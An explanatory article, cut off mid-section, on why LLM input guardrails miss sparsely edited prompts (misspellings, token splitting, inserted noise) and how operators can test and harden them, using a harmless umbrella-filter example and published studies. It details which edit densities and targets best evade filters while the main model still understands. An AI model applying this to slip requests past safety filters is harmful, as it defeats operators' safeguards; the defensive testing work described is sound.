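# Sparse text edits and input guardrails: why filters miss them, how edit density matters, and how to test and harden a filter

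## What input guardrails do and what a sparse edit is

An input guardrail is a filter that inspects a prompt before it reaches the main model, the language model that writes the answer. The filter allows the prompt, blocks it, or escalates it for a closer check. Companies use guardrails because the main model's safety training sometimes fails, and because they can change a filter without retraining the model. A few altered letters or stray words can cause many guardrails to classify a harmful request as harmless, even though the main model can still interpret it. A small change like this is called a sparse edit.

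As a harmless example, suppose a company runs a chatbot that must never discuss umbrellas, and puts a filter in front of it to catch messages about umbrellas.

### From prompt to answer

A user types "Where can I buy a cheap umbrella in central London?" The system receives a string of 51 characters, including spaces and punctuation. A tokenizer splits the string into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary, often a word or part of a word, and replaces each with a number that a model can calculate with. A common word like "umbrella" may be a single token, while a rare or misspelled word is usually split into several.

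The guardrail uses the tokens to compute a score, say 0.97, for how likely the prompt is to break the umbrella rule. Ordinary program code then compares the score with a threshold chosen by the operator. If the threshold is 0.5, the system blocks this prompt and shows the user a stock refusal. If the score were 0.2, the system would send the original text to the main model. That model has its own tokenizer, which may split the text differently, and it may still refuse on its own.

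Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, tested this kind of pipeline. Their guardrail was Jev, a model that returns a probability for whatever judgement a developer specifies, and their main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. They used 720 prompts labelled harmful and 250 harmless ones from XSTest, a benchmark built to expose excessive refusal. Without a guardrail, the main model answered 527 of the harmful prompts (73.2%). With Jev in front and a threshold of 0.5, it answered 17 (2.4%). Refusals of harmless prompts also rose from 3 (1.2%) to 27 (10.8%), and the harmless prompts that Jev blocked included a question about how best to choke an opponent in judo.

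Two error rates describe the guardrail itself. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful prompts that it lets through. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless prompts that it flags. Jev missed 22 of the 720 harmful prompts, or 3.1%, and flagged 24 of the 250 harmless ones, or 9.6%. The rates for the whole system are slightly different because the main model refused five of the 22 harmful prompts that Jev missed, and three harmless prompts that Jev had let through. A buyer should ask whether a vendor's error rates are for the guardrail alone or for the whole system.

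Neither rate means much without its threshold and test set. Lowering the threshold blocks more of everything, so misses fall and false alarms rise. How much the rates change depends on the prompts. Jev gave an average score of 0.98 to AdvBench, the larger of the two harmful sets, and 0.87 to the harmful prompts in XSTest. When Cognetti and Krishnamachari raised the threshold, the AdvBench results barely changed, while many more of the XSTest prompts got answers. The prompts in both sets are also plainly written, so a miss rate of 3.1% doesn't measure how often the filter misses edited text.

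The same experiment included a second arrangement that used escalation. The system blocked prompts that scored 0.9 or more and passed those below 0.3 straight to the main model. For scores in between, the main model wrote an answer and Jev scored it before the user could see it. Of the 970 prompts, 79 took this slower route.

### Rules, classifiers and judges

*SoK*, a survey by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), sorts guardrails by technique into written rules, trained classifiers and language models that act as judges.

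A written rule checks the characters in a prompt. It might be a list of forbidden words or a regular expression, which is a pattern that matches certain strings. For example, a rule could block every prompt that contains the string "umbrella", but it would miss "brolly" unless someone had listed that too. Rules are fast and need little compute, and anyone can see why one fired.

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples, reading either tokens or features that a program computes from the text. The developers collect thousands of prompts, some about umbrellas and some about other things, and training adjusts the classifier's weights until its scores separate the two groups. Such a filter can learn to recognise "brolly", and perhaps also "something to keep the rain off", but it is limited by its training. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language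 Models* (2025) points out that older moderation services learned a fixed set of labels and were not designed for the long, complex inputs of language models.

A language model acting as a judge reads the prompt together with an instruction, such as to decide whether the text asks about umbrellas. Some judges work in stages. For example, SelfDefend, a system in the survey by Wang and colleagues, summarises what the user intends and then assesses the summary. A language model judge uses considerably more computation than a rule or a small classifier.

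The line between classifiers and judges is blurry in practice. *ExpGuard* (2026) lists many of the well-known guardrails, including Meta's Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard, all of which are language models that developers trained further for safety classification. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) audited three guardrails and found that their verdicts still correlate with a word blocklist. This is limited evidence that the guardrails rely on individual words, because sentences with blocklisted words are probably harmful more often, and even a perfect judge would show some correlation.

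The audit also measured how closely guardrails agree, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed at 0.60, but Llama Guard agreed with them at only 0.34 and 0.30, even though all three are language models doing roughly the same job. An auditor who tests one guardrail therefore learns rather little about another.

### Counting an edit

A sparse edit changes a small share of a prompt's characters, words or tokens and leaves the meaning recoverable. If one letter in the example changes, the user is asking for a cheap "umbrolla", which any reader will understand. But the written rule no longer matches, and a classifier may receive unfamiliar fragments instead of a familiar token.

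Edit density is the share of a prompt's units that an edit changes or inserts, and it depends on whether the units are characters, words or tokens. Replacing "umbrella" with "umbrolla" in a prompt of ten words and 51 characters changes about 2% of the characters but 10% of the words. Suppose the tokenizer originally gives each word one token and the question mark another, for 11 in all. If it splits "umbrolla" into three tokens, the edited prompt has 13 tokens, 3 of them new, for a density of 23%.

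The umbrella question is about as long as the sentences in a published filter test. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) contains 3,901 short test sentences for hate-speech filters, with an average length of 8.87 words or 48.26 characters. Changing one letter in a sentence of that length alters 2.1% of the characters and 11.3% of the words. A claim that a filter "withstands 5% edits" is therefore meaningless without a unit. In the umbrella question, 5% of the characters is two or three letters, which could damage three of the ten words, while 5% of the words is half a word.

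The usual way to count changes is the Levenshtein edit distance, the smallest number of characters that one must insert, delete or change to turn one string into another. The distance from "umbrella" to "umbrolla" is 1. Character density is this count divided by the length of the text. Insertions change the length, so one must also choose whether to divide by the original or the edited length. Five words added to a ten-word question make up 33% of the edited prompt, but equal 50% of the original.

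Density also leaves out where the edits fall and how inserted words are arranged. A changed letter in "central" should matter much less to an umbrella filter than one in "umbrella". Somebody could add five words about gardening in one block after the umbrella question, or scatter them between its words, which is called interleaving. Both versions have the same density, but only interleaving breaks up the question's phrases.

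### The same problem in spam and abuse filtering

Email filters had this problem more than twenty years ago. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) recounts that statistical spam filters did well at first, until spammers began to break up telltale words and add words typical of honest mail. Engineers adapted the filters, and spammers found new tricks. The paper models this as a game in which a spammer edits a message only when getting it through is worth more than the edits cost. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) studied filters that add up a weight for each word and compare the sum with a threshold. Both filters tested were very vulnerable to added innocent words, though frequent retraining helped in preliminary tests. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) proposed a filter on which added words have no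 such effect. This does not solve the problem of disguised words, which hide the evidence of spam instead of outweighing it. Senders still use them. *Exploring Content Concealment in Email* (2024) reports 186 emails in which the sender had disrupted suspicious words for the filter without changing what the recipient saw.

Comment moderation has a similar history. In 2012 Sood, Antin and Churchill, in *Using Crowdsourcing to Improve Profanity Detection*, tested shared lists of swear words on 6,354 comments from a social news site. The lists caught between 20% and 41% of the profane comments, and the team attributed the misses to disguised spellings, misspellings and new slang. They also tried flagging near-matches by edit distance, but in a pilot this flagged "shirt" and the name Mike, so they exempted dictionary words and first names. With those exemptions, edit distance raised the share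 that the better list caught from 37% to only 42%. Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, found that small changes that human readers see through could also defeat seven trained hate-speech models, although models that worked from characters held up better than models that worked from words. Röttger and colleagues included five tests of unusual spelling in their test suite. Three of the four models they tried did worse on every one of these than on plainly spelled hate, and the best of the three fell from 98.6% accuracy to between 68% and 89%. The fourth caught only about 8% of the plainly spelled hate, so its results are little evidence of how spelling affects detection. Both studies tested Perspective, a commercial toxicity scorer from Google's Jigsaw unit. *The New York Times* had planned to use it as a first pass before its human moderators, according to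 *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017). Jigsaw is closing the service at the end of 2026.

### When an edited prompt causes harm

Dalvi and colleagues remark that a spammer will not alter an advertisement so heavily that it stops selling the product. Edits to a prompt are limited in the same way, because a request that the main model can't understand is useless to the sender.

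An edited harmful prompt therefore causes harm only if three conditions hold together:

- The guardrail misses it.
- The main model still understands the request and complies.
- Nothing notices the editing in time, whether a separate detector, a check on the answer or a human reviewer.

Wang and colleagues define a successful attack on a guarded system by the first two: the guardrail returns "allow", and the main model's response is harmful. The third belongs on the list because strange text can give itself away even when the guardrail finds nothing harmful in it, and an operator who is alerted can still stop the answer. As probabilities, with M for a miss, C for compliance and U for editing that goes unnoticed:

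P(harm) = P(M) × P(C given M) × P(U given M and C)

The Jev experiment gives rough values for the first two factors on unedited prompts. Jev missed 22 of 720 prompts, and the main model answered 17 of those 22. Multiplying the two rates gives the 2.4% above. "Answered" is a loose measure of compliance. One of the researchers read a random sample of 40 answers that the unguarded model had given to harmful prompts and found that six were safe.

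The word "given" matters because edits that hide a request from the guardrail may also confuse the main model or make the text look odd enough to notice. Rates from three separate experiments therefore can't simply be multiplied. Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, tested 15 guardrail models and found that simple changes to the input get past most of them. This finding is about M, and how much harm follows from it depends on the main model behind each guardrail and on whether anyone is looking for edited text.

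## Finding out why a filter misses edited text

Suppose the umbrella filter blocks "Where can I buy a cheap umbrella in central London?" but passes the same question spelled with "umbrolla". The miss alone doesn't show the operator what to repair, because there are four usual causes. The filter may match exact strings. The new spelling may have split a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens. The score may have depended almost entirely on that one word. Or the training data may have contained hardly any misspelled prompts. A filter that combines a word list with a classifier can have all four problems, so an operator should run the checks below on each component separately. None of the checks requires harmful text.

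### Exact matching

A written rule for the string "umbrella" misses "umbrolla". Adding variants to the list won't work as a general fix, because an eight-letter word has 200 variants with one letter replaced and 17,500 with two replaced, not counting insertions or deletions.

A tester can check whether a filter is matching strings by changing one letter inside the listed word, and then one letter elsewhere in the prompt. If every change inside the word switches the rule off and no change outside it has an effect, the filter is matching strings. Unlike a rule, which is either on or off, a classifier usually gives a score that changes by different amounts for different edits. An operator who owns the rules can read them instead of running this test. The usual fix is canonicalisation, which rewrites variants into one standard form before matching and is covered in its own section below.

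### Unfamiliar tokens

A trained classifier's tokenizer is nearly as literal as string matching, even though the classifier doesn't look for listed strings. Most current language models use byte-pair encoding, which *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes. A program splits a large body of text into bytes, finds the most frequent pair of neighbours, and adds the merged pair to the vocabulary as a new token. It repeats this many times and records the order of the merges. To encode a new prompt, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and applies the same merges in the same order, so the same word always produces the same tokens.

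One wrong letter interrupts the tokenizer's merges, so "umbrolla" might be split into "um", "bro" and "lla". The classifier then starts from the embeddings it learned for those fragments in other texts, where they had nothing to do with umbrellas.

To check for this, a tester can keep the spelling correct and change only how the text is split into tokens. The same vocabulary nearly always allows several splits of one string, so "umbrella" could go in as one token, as two or three fragments, or as eight letters. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) uses this design. Every version decodes to the same string, so any difference in the output must come from the split.

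The tester then compares the scores of the three prompts. Suppose the ordinary prompt scores 0.97, the correctly spelled but split prompt 0.45, and the misspelled prompt 0.40. Splitting then causes most of the drop. If the split prompt scored 0.95 instead, the classifier could evidently handle fragments, and the wrong letter would be the problem. The comparison works best when the forced split produces about as many fragments as the misspelling.

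This check requires feeding tokens directly to the filter. A service that accepts only text doesn't allow that, so its customers would have to ask the vendor to run the check. A good result in English doesn't carry over to other languages, according to the title of the 2026 paper, so the check should cover every language the filter serves.

### A score that rests on a few words

Take a prompt of ten words and a filter that adds up a score for each word, like the spam filters that Lowd and Meek studied, and blocks the prompt if the total is at least 4.5. (These are raw scores, not probabilities.) The strongest word contributes 3.0, the next 2.0, and the other eight 0.25 each:

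3.0 + 2.0 + 8 × 0.25 = 7.0

The prompt's total is 2.5 above the threshold, so the filter blocks it. If an edited word contributes nothing, editing just the strongest word lowers the total to 4.0, and the prompt passes. But editing all eight weak words, 80% of the prompt, would leave the total at 5.0, and the filter would still block it.

A second filter reaches the same 7.0 by giving every word 0.7. Spoiling three words leaves 4.9, so the filter still blocks the prompt. Spoiling a fourth lowers the total to 4.2, and the prompt gets through. Both filters give the unedited prompt the same score, so an ordinary accuracy test doesn't distinguish them. Even a test that spoils one word at random would expose the first filter's weakness in only one run out of ten.

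An operator can find out which kind of filter this is by masking one token at a time. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) does this to study refusals in reasoning models. It replaces each token in turn with a neutral mask, leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged, and measures how much the probability of refusal shifts. A prompt of L tokens takes L + 1 runs, including one on the untouched prompt. For a guardrail, the operator would record the change in its score instead, and the 11-token umbrella question would take 12 runs. If one or two tokens account for nearly all of the change, the score is concentrated. This check can miss a word that occurs twice, because the second copy keeps the score up while the first is masked.

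In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) revealed prompts to several guard models gradually, from left to right, and plotted the probability of "unsafe" after each step. The conventional guards became extremely confident that a prompt was unsafe as soon as a suspicious phrase such as "credit card details" appeared, even where the context made it harmless. The team had expected the probability to rise gradually as evidence accumulated. They were promoting their own guard, and their detailed plots cover three variants of one request, though they also produced curves for all of XSTest.

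A jump in the curve isn't always a fault. "Where can I buy a cheap" isn't about umbrellas until "umbrella" is added, so even a perfect filter's score would jump at that word. Masking has the same limitation, because it removes the word's meaning along with its spelling. Both checks show which words affect the score, but not whether the effect comes from their meaning or just their spelling.

To separate those two, one can put the word where it doesn't mean the forbidden thing. A sentence about a charity that acts as an "umbrella organisation" for food banks has nothing to do with rain. If the score still rises sharply, and doesn't for "parent organisation", the filter is relying on the word. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, designed a test like this for defences against prompt injection, which means instructions smuggled into a text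 to override those of the operator. They inserted one word typical of attacks into harmless prompts and, as a control, a random technical term of similar length and grammatical role. The attack word increased false refusals by up to 50%, and the controls did not. In *InjecGuard* (2024), two filters against prompt injection flagged a harmless sentence because it contained "ignore".

The same reliance on keywords can produce both these false alarms and the misses that concern us here. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) calls this a paradoxical dual failure: attacks that avoid the learned keywords get through, while harmless text that contains them gets blocked. So if odd false alarms in the logs all share a word, the operator has an easy hint about which words an edit would need to damage.

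### What addition leaves out

Most guardrails today are transformers, and a transformer doesn't add up word scores. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that a simple transformer can't represent such a sum, apart from trivial cases. The reason is attention, which mixes information from different tokens. It gives each token a weight, and the weights must add up to 1, so the result is a weighted average. The basic proof uses a single-layer transformer with no information about word order. That transformer gives exactly the same output for "umbrella" repeated three times as for "umbrella" once, whereas an additive filter would triple the score.

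They therefore describe each token by two numbers: a value, for what the token indicates by itself, and a weight, for how heavily it counts against the others. Suppose "umbrella" has a value of 12 and a weight of 9, and nine neutral words each have a value of 0 and a weight of 1. The score is 12 × 9/18 = 6.0. Adding nine more neutral words lowers it to 12 × 9/27 = 4.0, which is under the threshold of 4.5 even though "umbrella" is unchanged. In the additive filter, adding words with a value of 0 doesn't change the score. (A separate section covers evidence spread thinly through a long prompt.) Removing a word also has a different effect than in the additive filter. If "umbrella" is removed and "rainproof" remains, "rainproof" makes up a larger share of the average, so the score can fall by less than expected.

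The order of text in a prompt also matters. Lek and colleagues found that moving "credit card details" to another place in the prompt could reverse a guard's verdict. Li and colleagues put two harmless exam questions into one prompt and gave it to a version of Llama 3 trained to resist prompt injection. When the questions came from the MMLU benchmark, the model refused 6% of those placed first and 90% of those placed second. The undefended model refused 0.5% and 4%, respectively.

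A real guardrail also has many layers, and in each one the words can change one another's meaning, as "organisation" does to "umbrella". The additive example is still a fair illustration of why concentration is dangerous, but it shouldn't be used to predict how many edits a particular transformer can withstand. An operator has to measure that number or, for some classifiers, can prove it.

### Too few edited examples in training

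Training rewards a classifier for separating the examples it receives, by whatever means. If every umbrella prompt in the training set contains a correctly spelled "umbrella", learning that one word is enough, and training does not push the classifier to learn more. Li and colleagues argue that a classifier can reach a low training error using only a surface feature, such as a word, a topic or a position in the prompt, when that feature predicts the label much better than the sender's intent does. They say this happens to defences against prompt injection because explicit, stereotyped attacks dominate the training data.

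*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examines probes, small classifiers trained on a language model's internal states, which some researchers have proposed as safety filters. The probes scored at least 98.8% on held-back prompts from their training datasets, but caught only 0% to 43% of the prompts in two new harmful datasets. A classifier that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the familiar data, with most results above 95%.

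The team then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the prompts with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure. The probes labelled 8% to 37% of these prompts correctly and flagged most of them as harmful. When GPT-4o also paraphrased the harmless prompts, accuracy recovered to 83% to 100%. The probes had apparently learned the typical phrasing of the harmful datasets.

None of those prompts contained disguised spellings, so this is indirect evidence about edited text. But it shows that a filter can score almost perfectly on familiar data and still fail almost completely on unfamiliar data, and misspelled prompts are one kind of unfamiliar data.

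The direct check is to train one copy of the classifier further on edited prompts and another on the same number of plain ones, then test both on new edited prompts. If only the first copy improves, the training data was the problem. The edited set has to include both harmless and harmful prompts with typos, or the classifier may learn to treat typos as suspicious. It also helps to test with a kind of edit that was absent from the extra training, since the copy may have memorised only the kinds it was trained on. A buyer can't do any of this without the weights, but can ask the vendor how many training prompts contained edits, and of what kinds.

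If neither copy improves, the classifier may be too weak to read broken words. This weakness would matter less if the main model couldn't read them either.

### Why the main model often still understands

A language model can usually still understand text that is split into unfamiliar tokens. Zheng and colleagues gave three instruction-tuned models the questions from 20 benchmarks with every word split into single-character tokens. The spelling stayed correct, but the models had never been trained on such token sequences. On average, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 90.8% of its normal performance, Llama-3.1-8B kept 79.4% and OLMo-2-7B kept 62.0%.

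They also tested how a model interprets split words. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B to repeat a split word and correct any typos, it succeeded 92% of the time. When they showed it a split but correct word next to a real misspelling and asked which was misspelled, it did barely better than chance. Their explanation is that the model treats split words as misspelled, recognises them anyway, and has learned from instruction tuning to answer fluently however the question is written.

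In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) checked at each layer whether the internal states at a word's single letters pointed to the original whole word. They counted a word as recovered if it was among the five best matches at any of the letters. At the best layer, between 51% and 97% of the words were recoverable, depending on the model and the test. The team then subtracted the recovered word from the internal state. Accuracy dropped substantially when they started in the early layers and barely changed when they started late. Blocking attention between the letters of a word in the first five layers also reduced recovery. Because the team intervened on the models, these results are better evidence than a correlation, and they suggest that the models rebuild words early on and then work with the rebuilt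 words.

How well this works depends a lot on the model. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) ran the single-character test on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, and the last column is calculated by division.

| Model | Normal tokens | Single characters | Share kept |
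|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.6% | 93.0% | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 94.6% | 91.5% | 97% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2% | 86.8% | 93% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.9% | 86.4% | 95% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.3% | 58.6% | 69% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.9% | 24.0% | 41% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 93.6% | 88.3% | 94% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 82.8% | 69.6% | 84% |

Within the Qwen3 family, the decline is gentle down to 4 billion parameters and steep below that. The answers contained no mention of the strange tokens and no attempt to restore normal ones, so someone reading only the answers would not have known that anything was wrong with the questions.

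### Reading through noise

Splitting a word leaves all its letters in order. Zhuo and colleagues also tested a harsher edit to find a way to stop exam candidates from pasting questions into a chatbot. They inserted meaningless characters into the problems so densely that noise separated the letters of every word. Qwen3-30B, without its step-by-step thinking mode, still solved 43.4% of the problems, compared with 94.1% on clean text. Accuracy fell much further with more noise, as the next section describes.

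The first hypothesis was that the model, like a patient human, would spot the pattern, skip the noise, copy out the real letters one by one, and then solve the clean problem. Qwen3-30B wrote out a cleaned version in 67% of its answers. When that version was correct, 93% of the answers were right, compared with 28% when it contained errors and 33% when there was none. Llama3.1-70B wrote out a cleaned version only 5% of the time.

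But the model produced the cleaned text in whole words or large pieces of words, even after the team had shown it a sample answer split into single letters. The team concluded that the model understands the text before rewriting it. They call this implicit denoising: layer by layer, the model gives more weight to the real characters and recovers the meaning. Three other observations are consistent with this. Some attention heads, the units that distribute attention, put most of it on real characters. The internal states for clean and noisy versions of a problem stayed fairly similar, scoring above 0.6 in most layers, where 1 would mean that they point in the same direction. Long texts were also harder, whereas a fixed rule for skipping noise should work equally well at any length. An irrelevant introduction hardly affected accuracy on clean text (94.1% to 93.2%), but with the noise added,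 the longest introduction cut it from 43.4% to 5.2%.

This evidence makes implicit denoising plausible but doesn't prove it. Zheng and colleagues found that models write normal tokens however their input is split, so the whole words in the model's output are weak evidence of how it read the input. The length effect is ambiguous too, since a model that copied letters by rule might also make more mistakes in a long text. Unlike Yang and colleagues, Zhuo and colleagues didn't remove anything from the model to see whether accuracy would fall. They describe their analysis of the model's internals as an initial attempt, and they tested only inserted characters, not deleted or replaced ones, and only on mathematics and programming problems.

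### A small guardrail in front of a large model

Operators who want a fast, cheap filter often put a small model in front of a large one. Based on the figures above, a main model the size of Qwen3-32B would process split words almost as well as whole ones, while a guardrail the size of Qwen3-0.6B would lose more than half of its performance. Edits are dangerous when the guardrail misses them but the main model still understands the text.

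Those percentages are not miss rates, because the test measured arithmetic rather than moderation. One misread number ruins a mathematics problem, but a filter only has to notice that the message is about umbrellas, and a small model might manage that from fragments. The test also split every word, far more than a sparse edit does. On the other hand, it kept the spelling intact, and a real edit may change letters as well as tokens.

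Size isn't a dependable guide across model families either. Yang and colleagues tested models on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, with the text split into single characters. Qwen2.5-7B lost only 2.3 points, but Mistral-7B lost 58.4. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which lost 24.5, is the same size and family as the main model in Cognetti and Krishnamachari's guardrail experiment. That main model might well have had trouble with split words too, in which case a miss by the guardrail would have mattered less.

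A large guardrail doesn't close the gap automatically. When Wang, Wei and colleagues asked three language models directly whether prompts were safe, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time, including on the two harmful datasets on which the probes had collapsed. The probes drew on the internal states of those same three models, among others. The ability to recognise harm was available, and the small classifier on top had not learned to use it. (Both datasets are public and well known, so the language models may have met them in training.)

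An operator can look for the gap directly with harmless text, by asking the main model what each of a set of edited umbrella messages is about and then running the guardrail on the same messages. The gap consists of the messages that the main model identifies correctly but the guardrail scores below its threshold.

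## Working out how edit density changes the risk

The size of that gap changes with edit density. Heavier editing usually makes a request harder for the guardrail to recognise, but it also makes the request harder for the main model to understand and the editing easier to notice. The risk can therefore rise and then fall as density increases, and a test at a single density may miss the peak.

### Three curves

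The formula for harm in the first section multiplied three probabilities. Each of them depends on the density, d:

P(harm at d) = M(d) × C(d) × U(d)

M(d) is the guardrail's miss rate, C(d) is the share of missed prompts that the main model answers, and U(d) is the share of those answered prompts whose edits go unnoticed. C(d) can be no higher than the share of missed prompts that the main model understands, and it may be lower because the model may refuse some of them.

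Suppose an operator compares two umbrella filters in front of the same main model. Filter A's score depends on one or two words and filter B's depends on many, like the two additive filters in the previous section. All the numbers below are invented.

| Editing | A misses | B misses | Understood and answered | Unnoticed | Harm with A | Harm with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 3% | 80% | 100% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
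| Light | 30% | 5% | 75% | 90% | 20.3% | 3.4% |
| Medium | 60% | 50% | 45% | 50% | 13.5% | 11.3% |
| Heavy | 90% | 90% | 5% | 10% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

When editing goes from light to medium, filter A's misses double, but the share of missed prompts that the main model answers falls to 0.6 times its previous value, and the share that goes unnoticed falls to 0.56 times its previous value. Harm therefore falls by about a third, since 2 × 0.6 × 0.56 is about 0.67. Filter B's misses grow tenfold over the same step, so harm more than triples despite the other two changes.

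A tester who tried only light edits would conclude that editing hardly affects filter B. With only heavy edits, the tester would find that both filters miss 90% of the inputs tested and might replace both, even though heavy editing does the least harm in the table.

Real curves may look quite different from these. A filter that has learned to flag garbled text might recognise more harmful prompts at a high density than at a medium one. An alarm that goes off at a fixed number of odd words would make U(d) drop suddenly. An average over many prompts can look flat even if each prompt has a sharp peak at a different density.

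### How much noise a main model can read through

The best measurements of comprehension at high edit density come from Zhuo and colleagues, who put meaningless characters into school maths problems. They added one, two or three after every original character, so noise made up 50%, 67% or 75% of the text, far more than in a sparse edit. The table gives the share of GSM8K problems that each model solved.

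| Model | Clean | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% | 80.0% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3% | 82.2% | 61.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 96.4% | 79.8% | 52.2% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.8% | 66.3% | 34.3% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 95.6% | 57.5% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1% | 43.4% | 4.7% | 2.6% |

On clean text, the six rows are within 2.3 points of one another. With three noise characters, Qwen3-30B in thinking mode solves almost nothing, while DeepSeek-Reasoner still solves 70.6%. Results were similar on 100 programming problems, where DeepSeek-Reasoner's score fell from 60.8 to 40.8 and Qwen3-30B's, in thinking mode, fell from 53.2 to 0.8. An operator who tested only Qwen3-30B might therefore dismiss as too garbled text that DeepSeek-Reasoner can often still understand.

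Comprehension depends on more than density. Qwen3-30B in thinking mode solved 57.5% of the problems with one noise character per original character, but only 45.7% when Zhuo and colleagues varied the number randomly between zero and two, keeping the average at one. The model did better on a Chinese translation with the same amount of noise, probably because each Chinese character carries more information than a letter. Without thinking mode, accuracy at one noise character ranged from 43.4% to 78.8%, depending on how the prompt introduced the task. A test that uses a single prompt template can therefore seriously underestimate what the main model can read.

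Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, tested sparser edits that resemble ordinary typing mistakes. They changed one letter in 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the words, either by replacing it with a neighbour on the keyboard or by swapping it with the letter next to it. Their main experiments used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. Averaging the four models gives these accuracies for the keyboard slips:

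| Benchmark | Clean | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a passage) | 86% | 81% | 77% | 67% | 56% | 50% |
| PIQA (everyday physics, two options) | 80% | 71% | 63% | 53% | 49% | 50% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a text, four options) | 62% | 51% | 48% | 38% | 29% | 25% |
| GSM8K (maths problems) | 69% | 62% | 56% | 38% | 19% | about 0% |

Scores fall at every level of editing in the table, but they fall gradually. The guessing column shows how much room the scores on the right-hand side had left to fall. BoolQ loses the least at 10%, and the team calls it comparatively robust, but at 30% its score is only slightly above random guessing and had little room to fall further.

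Changing one letter in 30% of the words makes these models fail almost completely, while text that is half noise barely affects DeepSeek-Reasoner. Part of the reason is surely that the four models are much smaller. Another part is that insertion keeps all the original letters in order, while replacement removes some of them. The two studies also measure density in different units. Because of these differences, plotting both on one axis would not give a valid general comprehension curve.

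Larger models kept more of their accuracy under sparse edits too, but still lost some. Llama-3.3-70B, with slips in 10% of the words, lost about 1 point on GSM8K in one sample of 100 questions and 5 points in another. With swapped letters, it lost 13 and 16 points. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) describes the same pattern for typos in 1 to 16 tokens.

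It is less clear whether step-by-step reasoning helps. It raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy under one noise character, as the first table shows. But GPT-5.4 lost an average of 14.7 points to keyboard slips across the four benchmarks with reasoning on, and 9.3 with it off. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies the damage, but they used only 100 questions per benchmark for this comparison, so the difference of about 5 points could be due to chance.

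Added words are another matter. When Zhu and colleagues inserted fillers such as "um" and "you know" instead of damaging letters, none of the four open models lost as much as 5 points on any benchmark at any density. Fillers at natural pauses are gentler than unrelated text scattered through a sentence, so this doesn't settle how well models understand interleaved prompts. It does suggest that the comprehension curve can stay flat for one kind of edit while it falls steeply for another. (What added text does to the guardrail belongs to the section on long prompts.)

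### Which word the edit hits

Edits are most harmful when they change a word that nothing else in the prompt repeats. Among GSM8K problems that a model had solved on clean text, swapping letters made the answer wrong 77% of the time when it damaged a number and 33% of the time otherwise. The amount of text damaged had no clear effect of its own. Zhu and colleagues then added irrelevant sentences to the problems and damaged either those sentences or an equal length of relevant text. Damaging the relevant text lowered accuracy by 21.0 points, while damaging the irrelevant text lowered it by 2.5 points, which is within chance.

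The main model can understand the umbrella question without "cheap" and "central". If an edit makes "umbrella" unrecognisable, and nothing else in the prompt mentions rain, both the filter and the main model lose that evidence. The filter's miss is then harmless, because the main model can't identify what the user wants to buy. An operator therefore has to measure M(d) and C(d) on the same edited prompts.

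Maths problems are an unusually strict test, so a model that fails GSM8K at a given edit density may still understand a simple request at that density well enough to answer it.

### When the editing becomes noticeable

People often miss light edits. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, cite psychological studies in which readers understood misspelled text without much effort, sometimes without noticing the errors. Edits become more disruptive as density rises. In *Correcting the Autocorrect* (2020), a sentence about coffee stayed intelligible with errors in 3.75% of its characters but became very hard to understand at 15%, even for a human. Human raters in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) found text less natural as the typo rate rose from 10% to 40% and 70%, in all seven languages. At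 every rate, they found typos that imitated human slips more natural than random ones, so how noticeable edits are also depends on their kind.

A program can notice editing by counting. Suppose a spell-checker reads a prompt of n words and flags those that look wrong to it. It flags an ordinary word with probability p0 and an edited word with probability p1. In an unedited prompt, the expected number of flags is n × p0, and if the words are independent, the standard deviation is √(n × p0 × (1 − p0)). The operator sets the alarm at a cut-off some way above the average:

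cut-off = n × p0 + z × √(n × p0 × (1 − p0))

The number z controls the false alarm rate. With z = 1.645, about 5% of unedited prompts would set off the alarm if the counts followed a normal distribution (a bell curve).

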